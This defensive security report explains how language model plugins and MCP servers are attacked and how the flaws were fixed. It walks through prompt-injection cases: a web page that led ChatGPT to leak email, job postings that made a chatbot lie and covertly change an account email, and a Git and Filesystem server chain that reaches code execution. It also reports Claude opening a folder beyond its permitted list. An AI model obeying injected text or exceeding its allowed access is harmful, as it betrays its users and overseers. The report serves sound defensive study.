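# Security flaws in language model plugins: injection, broken access control, information disclosure, logic flaws and resource exhaustion

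## How a language model calls a plugin, and five ways the call can go wrong

A language model plugin is software that a model can call to read data or take an action, such as looking up an order, querying a database or sending an email. The model only produces text, so to use a plugin it writes a structured request. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. Most security flaws in plugins resemble flaws in ordinary web software that developers have known about for decades. With plugins, however, a model writes the request, and someone other than its user may influence what it writes.

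OpenAI introduced plugins in ChatGPT on March 23, 2023, at first for a small group of users. The launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), lists Expedia, Slack, Zapier and nine other companies as the first developers. Each developer supplied a manifest, a short file with one description of the plugin for people and another for the model, and the two descriptions could differ. OpenAI also reported that its testers had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information users sent them.

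Those plugins worked with one company's product. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to plugins from any developer. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google announced its support in April, and Anthropic donated the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the July 28, 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. A plugin that uses this protocol is called an MCP server, even when it runs on the user's own laptop.

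### One call from start to finish

An imaginary online shop runs an MCP server with tools to search the catalogue, look up an order, fill a basket and refund a purchase. A tool is one function that a plugin offers. A customer asks a chat assistant where order 1182 is. The assistant uses a model and a host, which is the program that runs the model, passes its requests to plugins and returns the results. Some papers call the host the orchestrator.

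The host first requests a list of the plugin's tools. In the Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026), this request is a message named `tools/list`, and the reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the form of its arguments. The schema for the order lookup has a single argument, `order_id`, which must be a string of characters. The host then copies all of this into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the definitions go into the system message, where a developer also puts standing instructions for the model. The plugin's author controls the text of these definitions. In their evaluation of ChatGPT plugins, Iqbal and co-authors observed that a model platform can interpret such ordinary-language descriptions too broadly or too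 narrowly.

Next the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call names `order_status` and sets `order_id` to "1182". The model composed that value from everything in its context, rather than taking it from a form the customer filled in, so anyone whose text was in that context could have influenced it. A value that reaches a plugin this way is model-mediated input.

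The host parses the text, recognises the tool's name and sends the plugin a `tools/call` message. This is the assistant's last chance to stop the call. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person SHOULD be able to refuse any call, and the host SHOULD show the arguments before sending them. In documents of this type, SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, which would be marked by MUST. A host that sends every call without asking may therefore be unwise, but it does not break the protocol.

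The plugin then looks up the order in the shop's database using its own credentials. The customer has no account there, so the plugin has to check that the person asking is the one who placed order 1182. In this harmless case the order is the customer's own, and the plugin returns a line of text with the shipping day, Tuesday, and a note from the courier.

The host adds that line to the context, and the model turns it into a sentence for the customer. The plugin's developer decides the format of a result, but the content can come from any source the plugin accessed. The courier wrote this delivery note, but other results might contain text from a product reviewer, a rival seller or whoever last edited a web page. The model reads that text in the same context as the customer's question and may respond with another tool call, which starts the cycle again. A host can let the cycle repeat for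 as many calls as the task requires.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation history stays with the host, and that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This sensibly limits what a malicious plugin can read, but it also means that the shop's plugin receives little more than a tool name and some arguments. The plugin usually has no way to determine whether the refund request came from the customer or from text on a web page.

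### A valid form and an unsafe value

A schema is not a substitute for security checks, though schemas have become quite good at constraining the arguments in a call. Since 2024 OpenAI has offered a strict mode that makes the arguments a model generates match the developer's schema, with some limits on what the schema can contain. The 2026 version of MCP also allows richer schemas, with conditions and alternatives.

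All of that concerns the form of the arguments, and a harmful argument can have the same form as a harmless one. A customer's own order number and a stranger's are both strings. The same is true of file names inside and outside the shop's picture folder, and of the addresses of a public website and an internal machine that only the shop's server can reach. A developer can and should restrict some arguments to a fixed list of values, but the shop's database, not the schema, records who owns an order. The schema also doesn't show where a call originated. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) got six orchestration frameworks to carry out calls that the model had merely repeated from an attacker's text.

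The OpenAI guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. For example, if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the application should supply the order number itself, and the refund tool should not ask the model for it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also limits what an attacker can do, because injected text cannot alter an argument that the model never writes. Injected text could still trigger the refund, so the application needs some other evidence that the customer wants one.

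### How an attacker's words reach an argument

The simplest attack comes from the user, who can type somebody else's order number into the chat and see what comes back. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide by PortSwigger, which makes software for testing web security, explains that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client able to send them. Customers with some technical skill can therefore bypass the model and call the server directly. The guide also warns that hiding a tool from some users does not stop them from calling it. The MCP specification lets a server show different tool lists to callers with different permissions, which keeps the model from attempting calls that would fail, but the server still has to check permission when a call arrives.

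Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although its author had no authority to give any. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the chat. Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates them. A database driver can mark a customer's name as data, so that the database will never execute it. Language models have no equivalent, which is why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent database injection.

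Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes an early demonstration with real plugins, from May 2023. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page through WebPilot, a third-party plugin for reading the web. Following instructions on the page, the model called a second plugin, Zapier, and retrieved the latest email from a Gmail account. As instructed, it then summarised the message in 20 words, encoded the summary, attached it to a web address and opened that address with WebPilot. Opening the address delivered the summary to whoever ran the site.

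Judging by that account, neither plugin malfunctioned. WebPilot opened the addresses it received, and Zapier fetched mail from an account that the user had connected. The harm came from the sequence of calls, which a page on the open web had determined. OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms, and acknowledged that this reduced the risks without eliminating them. Rehberger's demonstration used a different plugin, but it shows that a request to read a page can still carry data out in the address.

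Computer scientists would call that assistant a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traced the idea to an incident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file for its debugging output. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also updated the system's billing file, so it had permission to write there, which ordinary users did not. A user could therefore destroy the bills by naming the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because it checked whether the compiler, rather than the user, had permission to write to the file.

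The shop's plugin is much like that compiler. It holds a database password that works for every order, and it accepts order numbers from callers who should see only a few of them. If its only check is whether the database allows the lookup, every request passes. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* lists the confused deputy first among the attacks it covers, and discusses it for servers that pass requests on to other services. The model can also be a confused deputy. In Rehberger's demonstration, it had access to one person's mailbox and followed instructions from another person's web page.

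### What persists between calls

The order lookup has needed no memory so far, but most useful plugins depend on data from earlier calls, most obviously the conversation history. The host stores this history, including tool calls and their results, and feeds it to the model again on each turn. A hostile sentence in one tool result can therefore influence calls that the model generates much later. Anyone who can edit the stored history can also change the model's record of what happened.

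Login sessions last longer. A user links an email account to a plugin once, and the plugin keeps a token, a string that stands in for the password on later calls. Those calls are secure only if the token belongs to the right person and the right plugin holds it. Hosts may also store a user's approval of a tool so that they don't have to ask every time. But the list of tools on an MCP server may change, and an old approval may then cover a tool whose description or behaviour the user has never seen. The outside service also keeps its own records, such as the shop's stock levels, prices and balances, which can change between the call that reads them and the call that relies on them.

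The 2026 revision of MCP passes some of this state through the model. In the previous version, a remote server could issue a session identifier that was sent in the header of each request, where the model could not see it. The maintainers removed it, largely so that any copy of a server could answer any request. A server that needs memory across calls should now issue a handle. In the maintainers' example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back whenever it adds an item. The announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents this as an improvement because the model can see the handle, reason about it and pass it from one tool to another.

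It also means that the handle passes through the model. A basket number in the context can leak into a tool result, and an attacker can write text that tells the model to use a different one. The Model Context Protocol specification describes a handle on a server with logins as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. If callers have no login, having the handle is the only proof that they may use the basket, so it should be too random to guess and should expire. These instructions are marked as guidance in the specification, although servers do have a general obligation to implement proper access controls.

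### Five kinds of flaw

Security advisories use CVE numbers to identify individual published vulnerabilities and CWE numbers to identify kinds of weakness that many products may share. The table sorts plugin flaws into five kinds and gives the nearest CWE entries and an example from the imaginary shop for each.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | CWE relatives | Example in the shop plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
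| Injection | The plugin treats a value as code, or the value names a forbidden place | CWE-89 (SQL injection), CWE-78 (operating system commands), CWE-22 (file paths), CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) | The search tool pastes the customer's words into a database command, and the database executes part of them |
| Broken access control | Nobody checks who may act | CWE-306 (missing authentication), CWE-862 (missing authorization), CWE-639 (access through a key the caller chooses), CWE-441 (confused deputy) | The refund tool refunds any order, whoever asks |
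| Information disclosure | Data reaches the wrong reader | CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), CWE-209 (sensitive error messages) | The order lookup puts a buyer's home address into a chat that an outside seller can read |
| Logic flaw | Each step is valid and the outcome is wrong | CWE-840 (business logic errors), CWE-841 (steps out of order), CWE-367 (a change between check and use) | A customer applies a discount for buying three items, removes two and keeps the discount |
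| Resource exhaustion | Consumption has no limit | CWE-400 (uncontrolled consumption), CWE-770 (allocation without limits) | The search tool always offers another page of results, and the model keeps asking for it |

SQL is the language programs use to give commands to most databases. Server-side request forgery means making a server fetch data from an address the attacker chooses, often one that only the server can reach. It belongs with injection because the plugin accepts a dangerous value without checking what the value refers to.

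Injection and broken access control need separate repairs. Preventing a plugin from executing a search phrase as a command does not stop it from refunding a stranger's order, which requires checking who is calling and what they are allowed to do. Disclosure is a slightly awkward category because it describes a result, often caused by one of the other flaws. It is listed separately because data can reach the wrong reader even when every permission is correct, as Rehberger's demonstration showed.

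With language models, resource exhaustion can come from the input a plugin adds and from repeated calls. Model providers charge their customers for input, which includes tool descriptions and the results that tools return. The MCP specification recommends that hosts pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again, but a tool that keeps returning an error can keep the model trying until the host imposes a limit.

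Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the MCP specification, requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. The 2026 version lists the same four duties, which correspond roughly to injection, access control, exhaustion and disclosure. None covers logic flaws, and it is hard to see what could, because a general protocol cannot specify the discount rules of a particular shop.

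An earlier classification had a similar gap. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for language model applications. The entry on "Insecure Plugin Design", *LLM07*, gives five typical mistakes. Three concern what a plugin accepts: a single text field in place of separate arguments, configuration strings that can override whole settings, and raw SQL or program code. The other two concern authority. A plugin may authenticate users without explicit authorization for that particular plugin, or it may treat everything the model writes as if the user had written it. Excessive consumption had a separate entry in the list, and logic flaws are not among the five mistakes.

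The remedies in that entry are still sound: separate arguments with checks on type and range, as few privileges as the job allows, and manual confirmation for sensitive actions. But OWASP's premise that the application has no control over the execution of plugins, because the model drives them, is out of date. In the designs developers use today, the host or the application dispatches every call, so it can refuse a call if its developers wrote it to do so.

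Real cases often combine several of the five kinds of flaw. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model passes them to a plugin for managing source code. The plugin validates nothing and has weak access control, so it transfers the user's repositories to a new owner and locks the user out. The attack starts with prompt injection, but the plugin's developer could have stopped it without changing the model, by requiring the owner to confirm a transfer through a channel the model cannot write to.

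## SQL injection in the Apache Doris server

The imaginary shop's search tool has to turn a customer's words into a database query. The simplest way is to join strings, putting the search term between the fixed start and end of an SQL query.

```
"SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'"
```

When a shop's website inserts a customer's search text directly into an SQL query, a search for "teapot" returns the name and price of every product called teapot. A search for "baker's rack" fails because SQL uses apostrophes to mark where a piece of text begins and ends. The database takes `baker` as the whole value and tries to read `s rack'` as more SQL, so the customer has accidentally changed the structure of the query. An attacker can do this deliberately by putting valid SQL after the apostrophe. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026)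 defines SQL injection as input that the database can interpret as part of a command rather than as data.

A parameterised query keeps the two apart:

```
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?
```

The program supplies the search term separately, and the database treats all of it, apostrophes included, as the value for the question mark, so the term can't change the structure of the query. But the question mark can only stand for a value, not for the name of a table or a database, because the database needs those names to work out what the query means. A developer who lets callers choose a database therefore has to check the name in some other way.

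### One unchecked argument

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Its developers also publish an MCP server that lets a model run SQL queries and look up how tables are organised. Researchers at Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found an injection flaw in this server (CVE-2025-66335) while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers. They also found flaws in the servers for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service.

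According to Akamai, the Doris server verified a JSON Web Token, a signed string that identifies the user, each time somebody connected. It then assigned the user one of four clearance levels (Public, Internal, Confidential or Secret) and attached validators that were supposed to check every query before it ran. The documentation for version 0.6.0, Apache Doris' *Doris MCP Server*, lists 13 SQL keywords that the server blocked by default, including `DROP` and `DELETE`. It also lists multiple statements chained with semicolons as something the server would detect.

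The server ran queries through the function `exec_query`, which takes five parameters: the query, a database name (`db_name`), the name of a catalog (a collection of databases), a maximum number of rows and a timeout. It put `db_name` in front of the query in the same string without validating it, so a name containing a semicolon could end the intended command and start another. Judging by Apache Doris' *test_sql_injection.py*, which tests the fix, the name went into a short command that selects a database, and the caller's query came after it.

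The validator should still have caught the extra command, but Akamai found that it checked only the first part of the query. An attacker could therefore hide a forbidden statement after a harmless beginning.

Sources differ on how much damage the flaw allows. Akamai reports that an attacker with access to a connected client could execute arbitrary commands on the victim's Doris database. Apache's public announcement, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), rates the flaw "moderate" and describes unintended SQL statements that bypass validation and access restrictions. OSV, a public vulnerability database, scores it 5.3 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-66335* (2026), on the assumption that an attacker could read some data but change none. The damage probably depends on the database account that the server uses, since an injected command has only that account's permissions. In version 0.6.0 the default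 was `root`, an administrator's account, so Akamai's assessment seems closer to the truth for a default installation.

Akamai contacted Apache on November 27, 2025, and Apache issued a patch on December 30. The public announcement on April 17, 2026, listed version 0.6.1 and later as safe. According to the tests, the repaired server rejects database names that are empty or too long, or that contain spaces or punctuation such as quotation marks and semicolons. It then encloses an accepted name in backticks, which Doris uses to mark names. The validator now examines every statement in a string. The server also passes the caller's identity with each query, because it used to skip its security checks when the identity was missing.

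The check on the name is probably the main defence against this particular attack. One test gives the validator a string modelled on the original attack, in which a `SELECT` on a sensitive table follows the command that selects a database. The test doesn't require the validator to reject the string. According to a comment, checks on table access would handle that, "if configured".

Version 0.6.1 also fixed a second injection flaw, CVE-2025-66336, which Kirs announced in June in *CVE-2025-66336* (2026). The server pasted a database name into a metadata query, which looks up information about tables, and ran the query without the caller's authorization. An attacker could therefore see metadata from databases outside their permitted scope. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66336* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 8.1. It is hard to see why it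 scores so much higher than a flaw that let attackers run their own SQL. It was also easier to prevent. The tests suggest that the query compared the name as a text value, in which case a parameterised query would have stopped the attack.

### A model or a direct caller

The malicious database name could have come from a model or from someone calling the server directly. In the 0.6.0 documentation, `db_name` is an optional string argument of the `exec_query` tool, so a model can fill it in. An attacker could plant instructions in a document or a database row to try to get the model to write a particular string there, and the schema would accept it. This could happen even if the server runs as a local process that nobody can reach over the network. Akamai doesn't report trying the attack through a model, so this is an inference from the tool's design, and some models might refuse to write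 the string.

Attacking the server directly was easier, because it used HTTP by default and listened on every network address of its machine. Version 0.6.0 supported three login methods, but all were off unless the operator enabled one. This default seems inconsistent with Akamai's description of a token check at every connection, which presumably applies to installations with login enabled. Where login was off, anyone who could reach the server could send it a tool call with any database name. OSV's score is based on this kind of attacker, who has no privileges and needs no help from a user.

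The fix is in the server, so it works whether an attack comes through the model or from a direct caller. A filter on the model's input would not have stopped direct callers.

### When the whole query is the input

Checking `db_name` properly doesn't solve the larger problem that `exec_query` takes a complete SQL query as its main argument. Many database plugins exist to run SQL that a model writes, so that people can ask questions the developers didn't anticipate. Parameterisation can't protect such a query as a whole, because it only stops values from changing a query structure that a developer wrote in advance, and here the model writes the structure too.

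Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that a language model usually doesn't create the underlying vulnerability but gives an attacker a way to reach it. This fits the `db_name` case well, but it fits a free-form query tool less well because that tool can do damage without any coding mistake. If a stranger's text leads the model to write a query that deletes a table, the tool runs the query as its developer intended.

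*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this problem, more than a year before MCP appeared. The researchers built a test website for job postings, with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database. The chatbot used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the tables, ran the SQL the model wrote, and returned the results to the model so it could write an answer. The database account had every permission, which the researchers concede was naive, but they wanted to test the model as the only safeguard.

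The researchers ran seven attacks against GPT-3.5, 30 times each. With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot would delete a table, alter a user's record or list everyone's contact details on request. They then told the model in the prompt never to modify data. It refused a simple request to ignore its instructions and delete a table, but complied every time the message also included a made-up record of the same request succeeding. A second restriction limited users to their own records, but a user could get around it by claiming to be someone else.

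In the other two attacks, the malicious text was in a job posting, so the attacker never had to use the chatbot. One posting made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This always worked on a version that could run one query per question, and worked 60% of the time on an "agent" version that could run several. The other posting made the agent change somebody's email address, which would let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the user's original question as if nothing had happened. This attack succeeded in every run on the agent, but could not work on the single-query version because it needed more than one query.

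Most of the attacks also worked on the other six models tested, including Llama 2 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it.

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) went beyond the test website and added a second framework, LlamaIndex, and five existing open-source applications. They hired a red team to attack the applications and look for weaknesses, and it found vulnerabilities in all five. An automated tool found 48% of the red team's attacks. In a follow-up article, *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) report that the multi-query attack from stored text did work with GPT-4 in three of the applications.

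The article also cites three CVEs in frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering. Public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way are still rare, which the article attributes to limited disclosure and the novelty of these systems. These success rates all come from models that are now years old, and newer ones may well refuse more often. Pedro and colleagues advise developers not to rely on refusals, because a model's resistance did not stop a determined attacker in their tests.

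### What each remedy leaves open

The strictest option is to give up free-form SQL. The developer writes a fixed set of queries, and the model supplies only typed arguments, such as an order number or a range of dates. Arguments passed as parameters can't be executed as SQL. However, the plugin can then answer only questions the developer foresaw, and it still has to check who is asking. Table and database names need a separate check, ideally against a list of allowed names.

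A parser is more flexible because the model can write any SQL, and the plugin then permits only certain statements, typically `SELECT`. In one of the five applications that Pedro and colleagues examined, code that disallowed writes blocked both the direct attempts to modify data and the multi-query attack. But a parser has to interpret every query the way the database does, which is easy to get wrong. According to its list of code changes, Apache Doris repaired the MCP server again after version 0.6.1, because a query that began with a comment could escape both the detection of `SELECT` statements and the limit on rows. A list of permitted statements is safer than a list of forbidden keywords, which fails if it omits a dangerous one, but even with a perfect parser it allows a `SELECT` that reads somebody else's records.

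A database rejects any change attempted through a read-only account, however the attacker disguises the command. Pedro and colleagues found that using such an account stopped all of their attacks that modified the database, with negligible slowdown. The restriction should apply to the account and not just to a setting in the plugin. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Doris security advisories* lists an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-58337, that let users with read-only access bypass the MCP server's own read-only mode and make changes.

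A read-only account doesn't protect confidential data in the tables it can read. Permissions in the 2023 study applied to whole tables, so an account that could read one user's email address could read everyone's. The researchers rewrote each query so that it read only the current user's rows, which took about two milliseconds. The developer has to specify every sensitive table and the rule for it, and the rewriting code has to parse SQL correctly, so it has the same weakness as the parser.

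Another way to limit what callers can read is to give each one a different database account. Version 0.6.0 of the Doris server introduced login tokens that carry database credentials, so each customer's queries can run under that customer's account. The database then applies the customer's permissions instead of those of a powerful shared account, which makes the server much less vulnerable to the confused deputy problem.

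None of these measures prevents prompt injection through a row the user is allowed to read. The job posting that made the chatbot say there were no jobs would work just as well with a read-only account. Pedro and colleagues had a second model screen query results for hidden instructions before they reached the first model. It caught both job-posting attacks and added about 0.4 seconds per query, but they consider it a partial defence because an attacker can try to manipulate the second model too.

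Version 1.0 of the Doris server combines several of these remedies. According to Apache Doris' *MCP Server* documentation, it runs only read-only statements and requires a login for HTTP connections from other machines. By default, a query returns at most 100 rows and runs for at most 30 seconds. The documentation also recommends a dedicated read-only account with access to as few databases as possible, because the model can see whatever the account can. The documentation describes the server as a poor fit for untrusted data and advises users to review tool calls before running them.

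## File paths and web addresses beyond the permitted area

The Doris database executed part of a name as a command, but an argument can also do harm without being executed, by naming a place the tool was never meant to use. Suppose the imaginary shop's plugin has a tool that returns a product photo, with the file name as its only argument. The developer wants the tool to read from the picture folder, but the operating system will open any file that the plugin's account can read, including last year's invoices. A tool that fetches web pages has the same problem with addresses, because the shop's server can connect to machines that outsiders can't reach.

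Security researchers call this flaw path traversal when it involves files and server-side request forgery (SSRF) when it involves network requests. To prevent either, the plugin has to determine which location the value refers to and check it against the locations it permits. A parameterised query would not help, because the plugin already treats the value as data.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

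Most software developers use Git to record the history of their code, and a folder with such a history is called a repository. Anthropic maintained an official MCP server, mcp-server-git, that lets a model inspect a repository and record changes to it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), the server was also meant to show other developers how to expose repositories to language models safely. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a report by the security start-up Cyata, describes three flaws that its researchers found in 2025 by reading the server's code.

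The first flaw (CVE-2025-68145) involves the launch setting `--repository`, which lets the person installing the server name the one repository it should work on. Each tool call also has an argument, `repo_path`, that specifies which repository to open. The server never compared the two, so an assistant that was supposed to work on the shop's website could open any other repository on the same computer, such as the owner's private projects. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the path validation as missing, which is more accurate than Cyata's description of the flaw as a bypass of path validation.

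The second flaw (CVE-2025-68143) was in `git_init`, which creates a new repository. The other tools worked only on existing repositories, which limited what an attacker could open. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), `git_init` accepted any folder the server process could reach, and the other tools could then work on that folder too. An attacker could turn a folder of login keys into a repository and use the ordinary Git tools to bring its contents into the model's context. Cyata acknowledges that this doesn't send the keys to the attacker. The model would need another tool for that, such as one that opens web addresses, which Rehberger's demonstration used to get the email out of the mailbox.

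The third flaw (CVE-2025-68144) is an argument injection. Command-line programs usually treat a value that begins with a dash as an option, which changes how the program behaves. The `git_diff` tool compares files with an earlier version, and its `target` argument should name that version. The server put this value on Git's command line unchanged, so Git treated a value with a leading dash as an option. One of Git's options saves the comparison to a file, which let an attacker overwrite any file the server could write to. This usually left the file empty, because the comparison was usually empty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists the same weakness in `git_checkout`, which switches between versions.

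Argument injection resembles SQL injection in that a value changes the structure of a command. The attacker has less freedom because they can only choose among Git's existing options, but in this case one option was enough to destroy files.

According to Cyata, an attacker can exploit all three flaws through indirect prompt injection, for example in a project's introductory file, a bug report or a web page that a coding assistant reads. Severity scores for the argument injection vary. INCIBE lists 6.3 out of 10, or medium, under the newest version of the scoring system. Under the previous version, GitLab, which runs a public database of vulnerabilities, gives 7.1 and The Hacker News (2026) gives 8.1. These scores cover that flaw alone, but the most serious attack Cyata found combined the Git server with a second plugin.

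### Two servers that were dangerous together

Cyata sent Anthropic its first report, on the unchecked paths and `git_init`, on June 24, 2025. The report was marked "informative" a day later, which in practice meant that nobody planned to act on it, so the researchers looked for something with more direct consequences.

The Git server couldn't write a file with contents of the attacker's choosing. Many users had another tool that could, either Anthropic's Filesystem server, which reads and writes files in folders that the user permits, or a similar function built into their code editor. These tools could write text but couldn't run it or mark it as executable. Cyata's first idea was to use the scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, but it failed because those scripts must be marked as executable.

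The researchers then found a different Git feature that did not need this permission. A repository's settings file can contain commands that Git runs whenever somebody adds a file of a certain type. An attacker could have the model create a repository in a folder where the Filesystem server was allowed to write, use the Filesystem server to write the settings, and then use the Git server to add a file of that type. Git would then run the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

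The Filesystem server wrote text to a permitted folder, as intended, and the Git server's `git_init` created empty repositories. Each action seems harmless alone, but together they were dangerous because both servers worked on the same disk and Git treats certain text files as instructions. MCP's designers intended to keep servers from seeing into one another, but that separation covers messages, not the files on the computer. Cyata's researchers told The Register, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, that the servers made "a toxic combination" even though each might look safe in isolation.

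Cyata also writes that the flaws work on any configuration "out of the box". That is fair for reading other repositories and overwriting files, but running code also required a file-writing tool, which Cyata says most setups had.

The second report, which covered the argument injection and the code execution, went to Anthropic on July 6. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. It then removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, saying the server was only meant for existing repositories. The other two fixes followed on December 17, 2025, nearly six months after the first report, and the advisories for all three flaws appeared the same day. The advisories for the two flaws fixed in December list 2025.12.17 as the safe version, but the release users could install was 2025.12.18.

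According to OSV, the repaired server works out the true locations of the configured and requested repositories before Git runs, and refuses the call if the requested one is not inside the configured one. For `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, the server rejects any value that starts with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value names a real version. The second check is probably stronger, because it accepts only what the tool needs.

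TechRadar reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack. Some users may have unknowingly stayed exposed after December. Giuseppe Trovato, head of research at Geordie, explains in a guide to installing the fixes that uvx, the recommended program for starting the server, can keep running an old copy from its cache or one the user installed separately.

Even after the repair, the last steps of Cyata's attack seem to remain possible if a file-writing tool can change the settings of the one repository that the Git server is allowed to use. Cyata notes that some file-writing tools have become more restrictive, but it still advises users to check which servers they run together.

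### Comparing a path with a folder

The repaired Git server finds the true location of a path before comparing it with the permitted folder. Developers often skip this step and compare the text of the path instead. Suppose the shop's photo tool may read only from `/shop/pictures` but accepts any path that begins with those characters.

| Requested path | Begins with `/shop/pictures`? | In the picture folder? |
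|---|---|---|
| `/shop/pictures/teapot.jpg` | Yes | Yes |
| `/shop/pictures-unreleased/kettle.jpg` | Yes | No, this is a neighbouring folder with a longer name |
| `/shop/pictures/../invoices/may.pdf` | Yes | No, because two dots mean "go up one folder" |
| `/shop/pictures/latest.jpg`, a link to `/shop/drafts/mug.jpg` | Yes | No, the file itself is in the drafts folder |

The link in the last row is a symbolic link, an entry on the disk that points to another file or folder. A program that opens the link gets the file or folder it points to.

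Anthropic's Filesystem server had the flaw in the second row (CVE-2025-53110). *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, showed that the server compared only the beginning of the path with the permitted folder, so a folder next to the permitted one could pass if its name began the same way. The method in the third row would not have worked, because the server removed any double dots before the comparison. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives the consequence as access to unintended files, and Beber's tests included both reading and writing.

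Beber's other finding (CVE-2025-53109) concerned symbolic links and was more serious, because the flaw gave access to the whole disk. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the permitted folders. But the error-handling code treated this error as a sign that the file didn't exist yet, as happens when a model is creating one. It therefore checked the folder that contained the link instead, and because that folder was permitted, the server opened the forbidden target.

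To exploit this, someone first had to put a link in place. In Beber's demonstration, a person with a limited account on the same machine created the link, and a copy of Claude running under a more powerful account followed it. He could then run a program of his choice by writing to a file that macOS reads when a user logs in. In one test Claude opened a folder outside its permitted list and only afterward remarked that it had done so and that this might be a security vulnerability. Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on July 1. Cyata's attack did not depend on these flaws, because it used the Filesystem server only to write inside the permitted area.

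A correct check converts both the permitted folder and the requested path to their full form, removing double dots and following every link, and then compares whole folder names. In the example, the path must begin with `/shop/pictures/`, including the final slash, which rules out the neighbouring folder. The tool should then open the path it checked, not the one it received. A new file has no location to look up yet, so the tool should resolve and check the folder that will contain it. If any step produces an unexpected error, the tool should refuse the request.

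The shop could avoid most of this work by having the model supply a product number and using the shop's own code to find the photo. A general file server can't do that, because its users want to open files that nobody listed in advance. Its best second defence is to run under an operating-system account that can read only the permitted folders, so a mistake in the path check exposes little.

### What a server can reach

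Web addresses are harder to check than file paths because the shop controls its own disk, but a domain name's owner chooses which machine the name points to and can change that choice at any time.

A plugin running on a company's server can reach internal addresses that an outsider's browser cannot, either because a firewall blocks the outsider's connection or because the address works only inside the company's network. The plugin can connect to other machines on the private network, such as a staff database or a printer. It can also use the loopback address, by which a computer connects to itself, to reach services that accept connections only from their own machine. Developers often leave these services without a password because they assume no outsider can reach them.

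Rented cloud machines usually have a more valuable target, the metadata service. A machine can look up information about itself at this fixed internal address, including temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes this risk in auth-fetch-mcp, a server that lets assistants read web pages behind a login. If the server ran on a machine rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a single call to its fetch tool could return those credentials. A second tool, for downloading media, could save them to disk.

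Servers that control a web browser add another risk, because the browser may be logged in to the user's accounts. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) mentions a public report that raised this problem with Microsoft's Playwright server. It also mentions public reports of SSRF in a web-fetching server from the official MCP collection.

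How much an attacker gains also depends on how they reach the tool. An attacker who calls the server directly receives the result, but one who uses prompt injection must still get it out of the victim's conversation. The attacker doesn't need to see the result when the request itself changes something on an internal service.

### Five repairs and the evidence for them

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on October 6, 2026, reported that five organisations had each repaired an SSRF flaw in an MCP server: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who also wrote the *Security Considerations* document under the surname Syed, had reported all five flaws. The public evidence is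 much better for Google than for the others.

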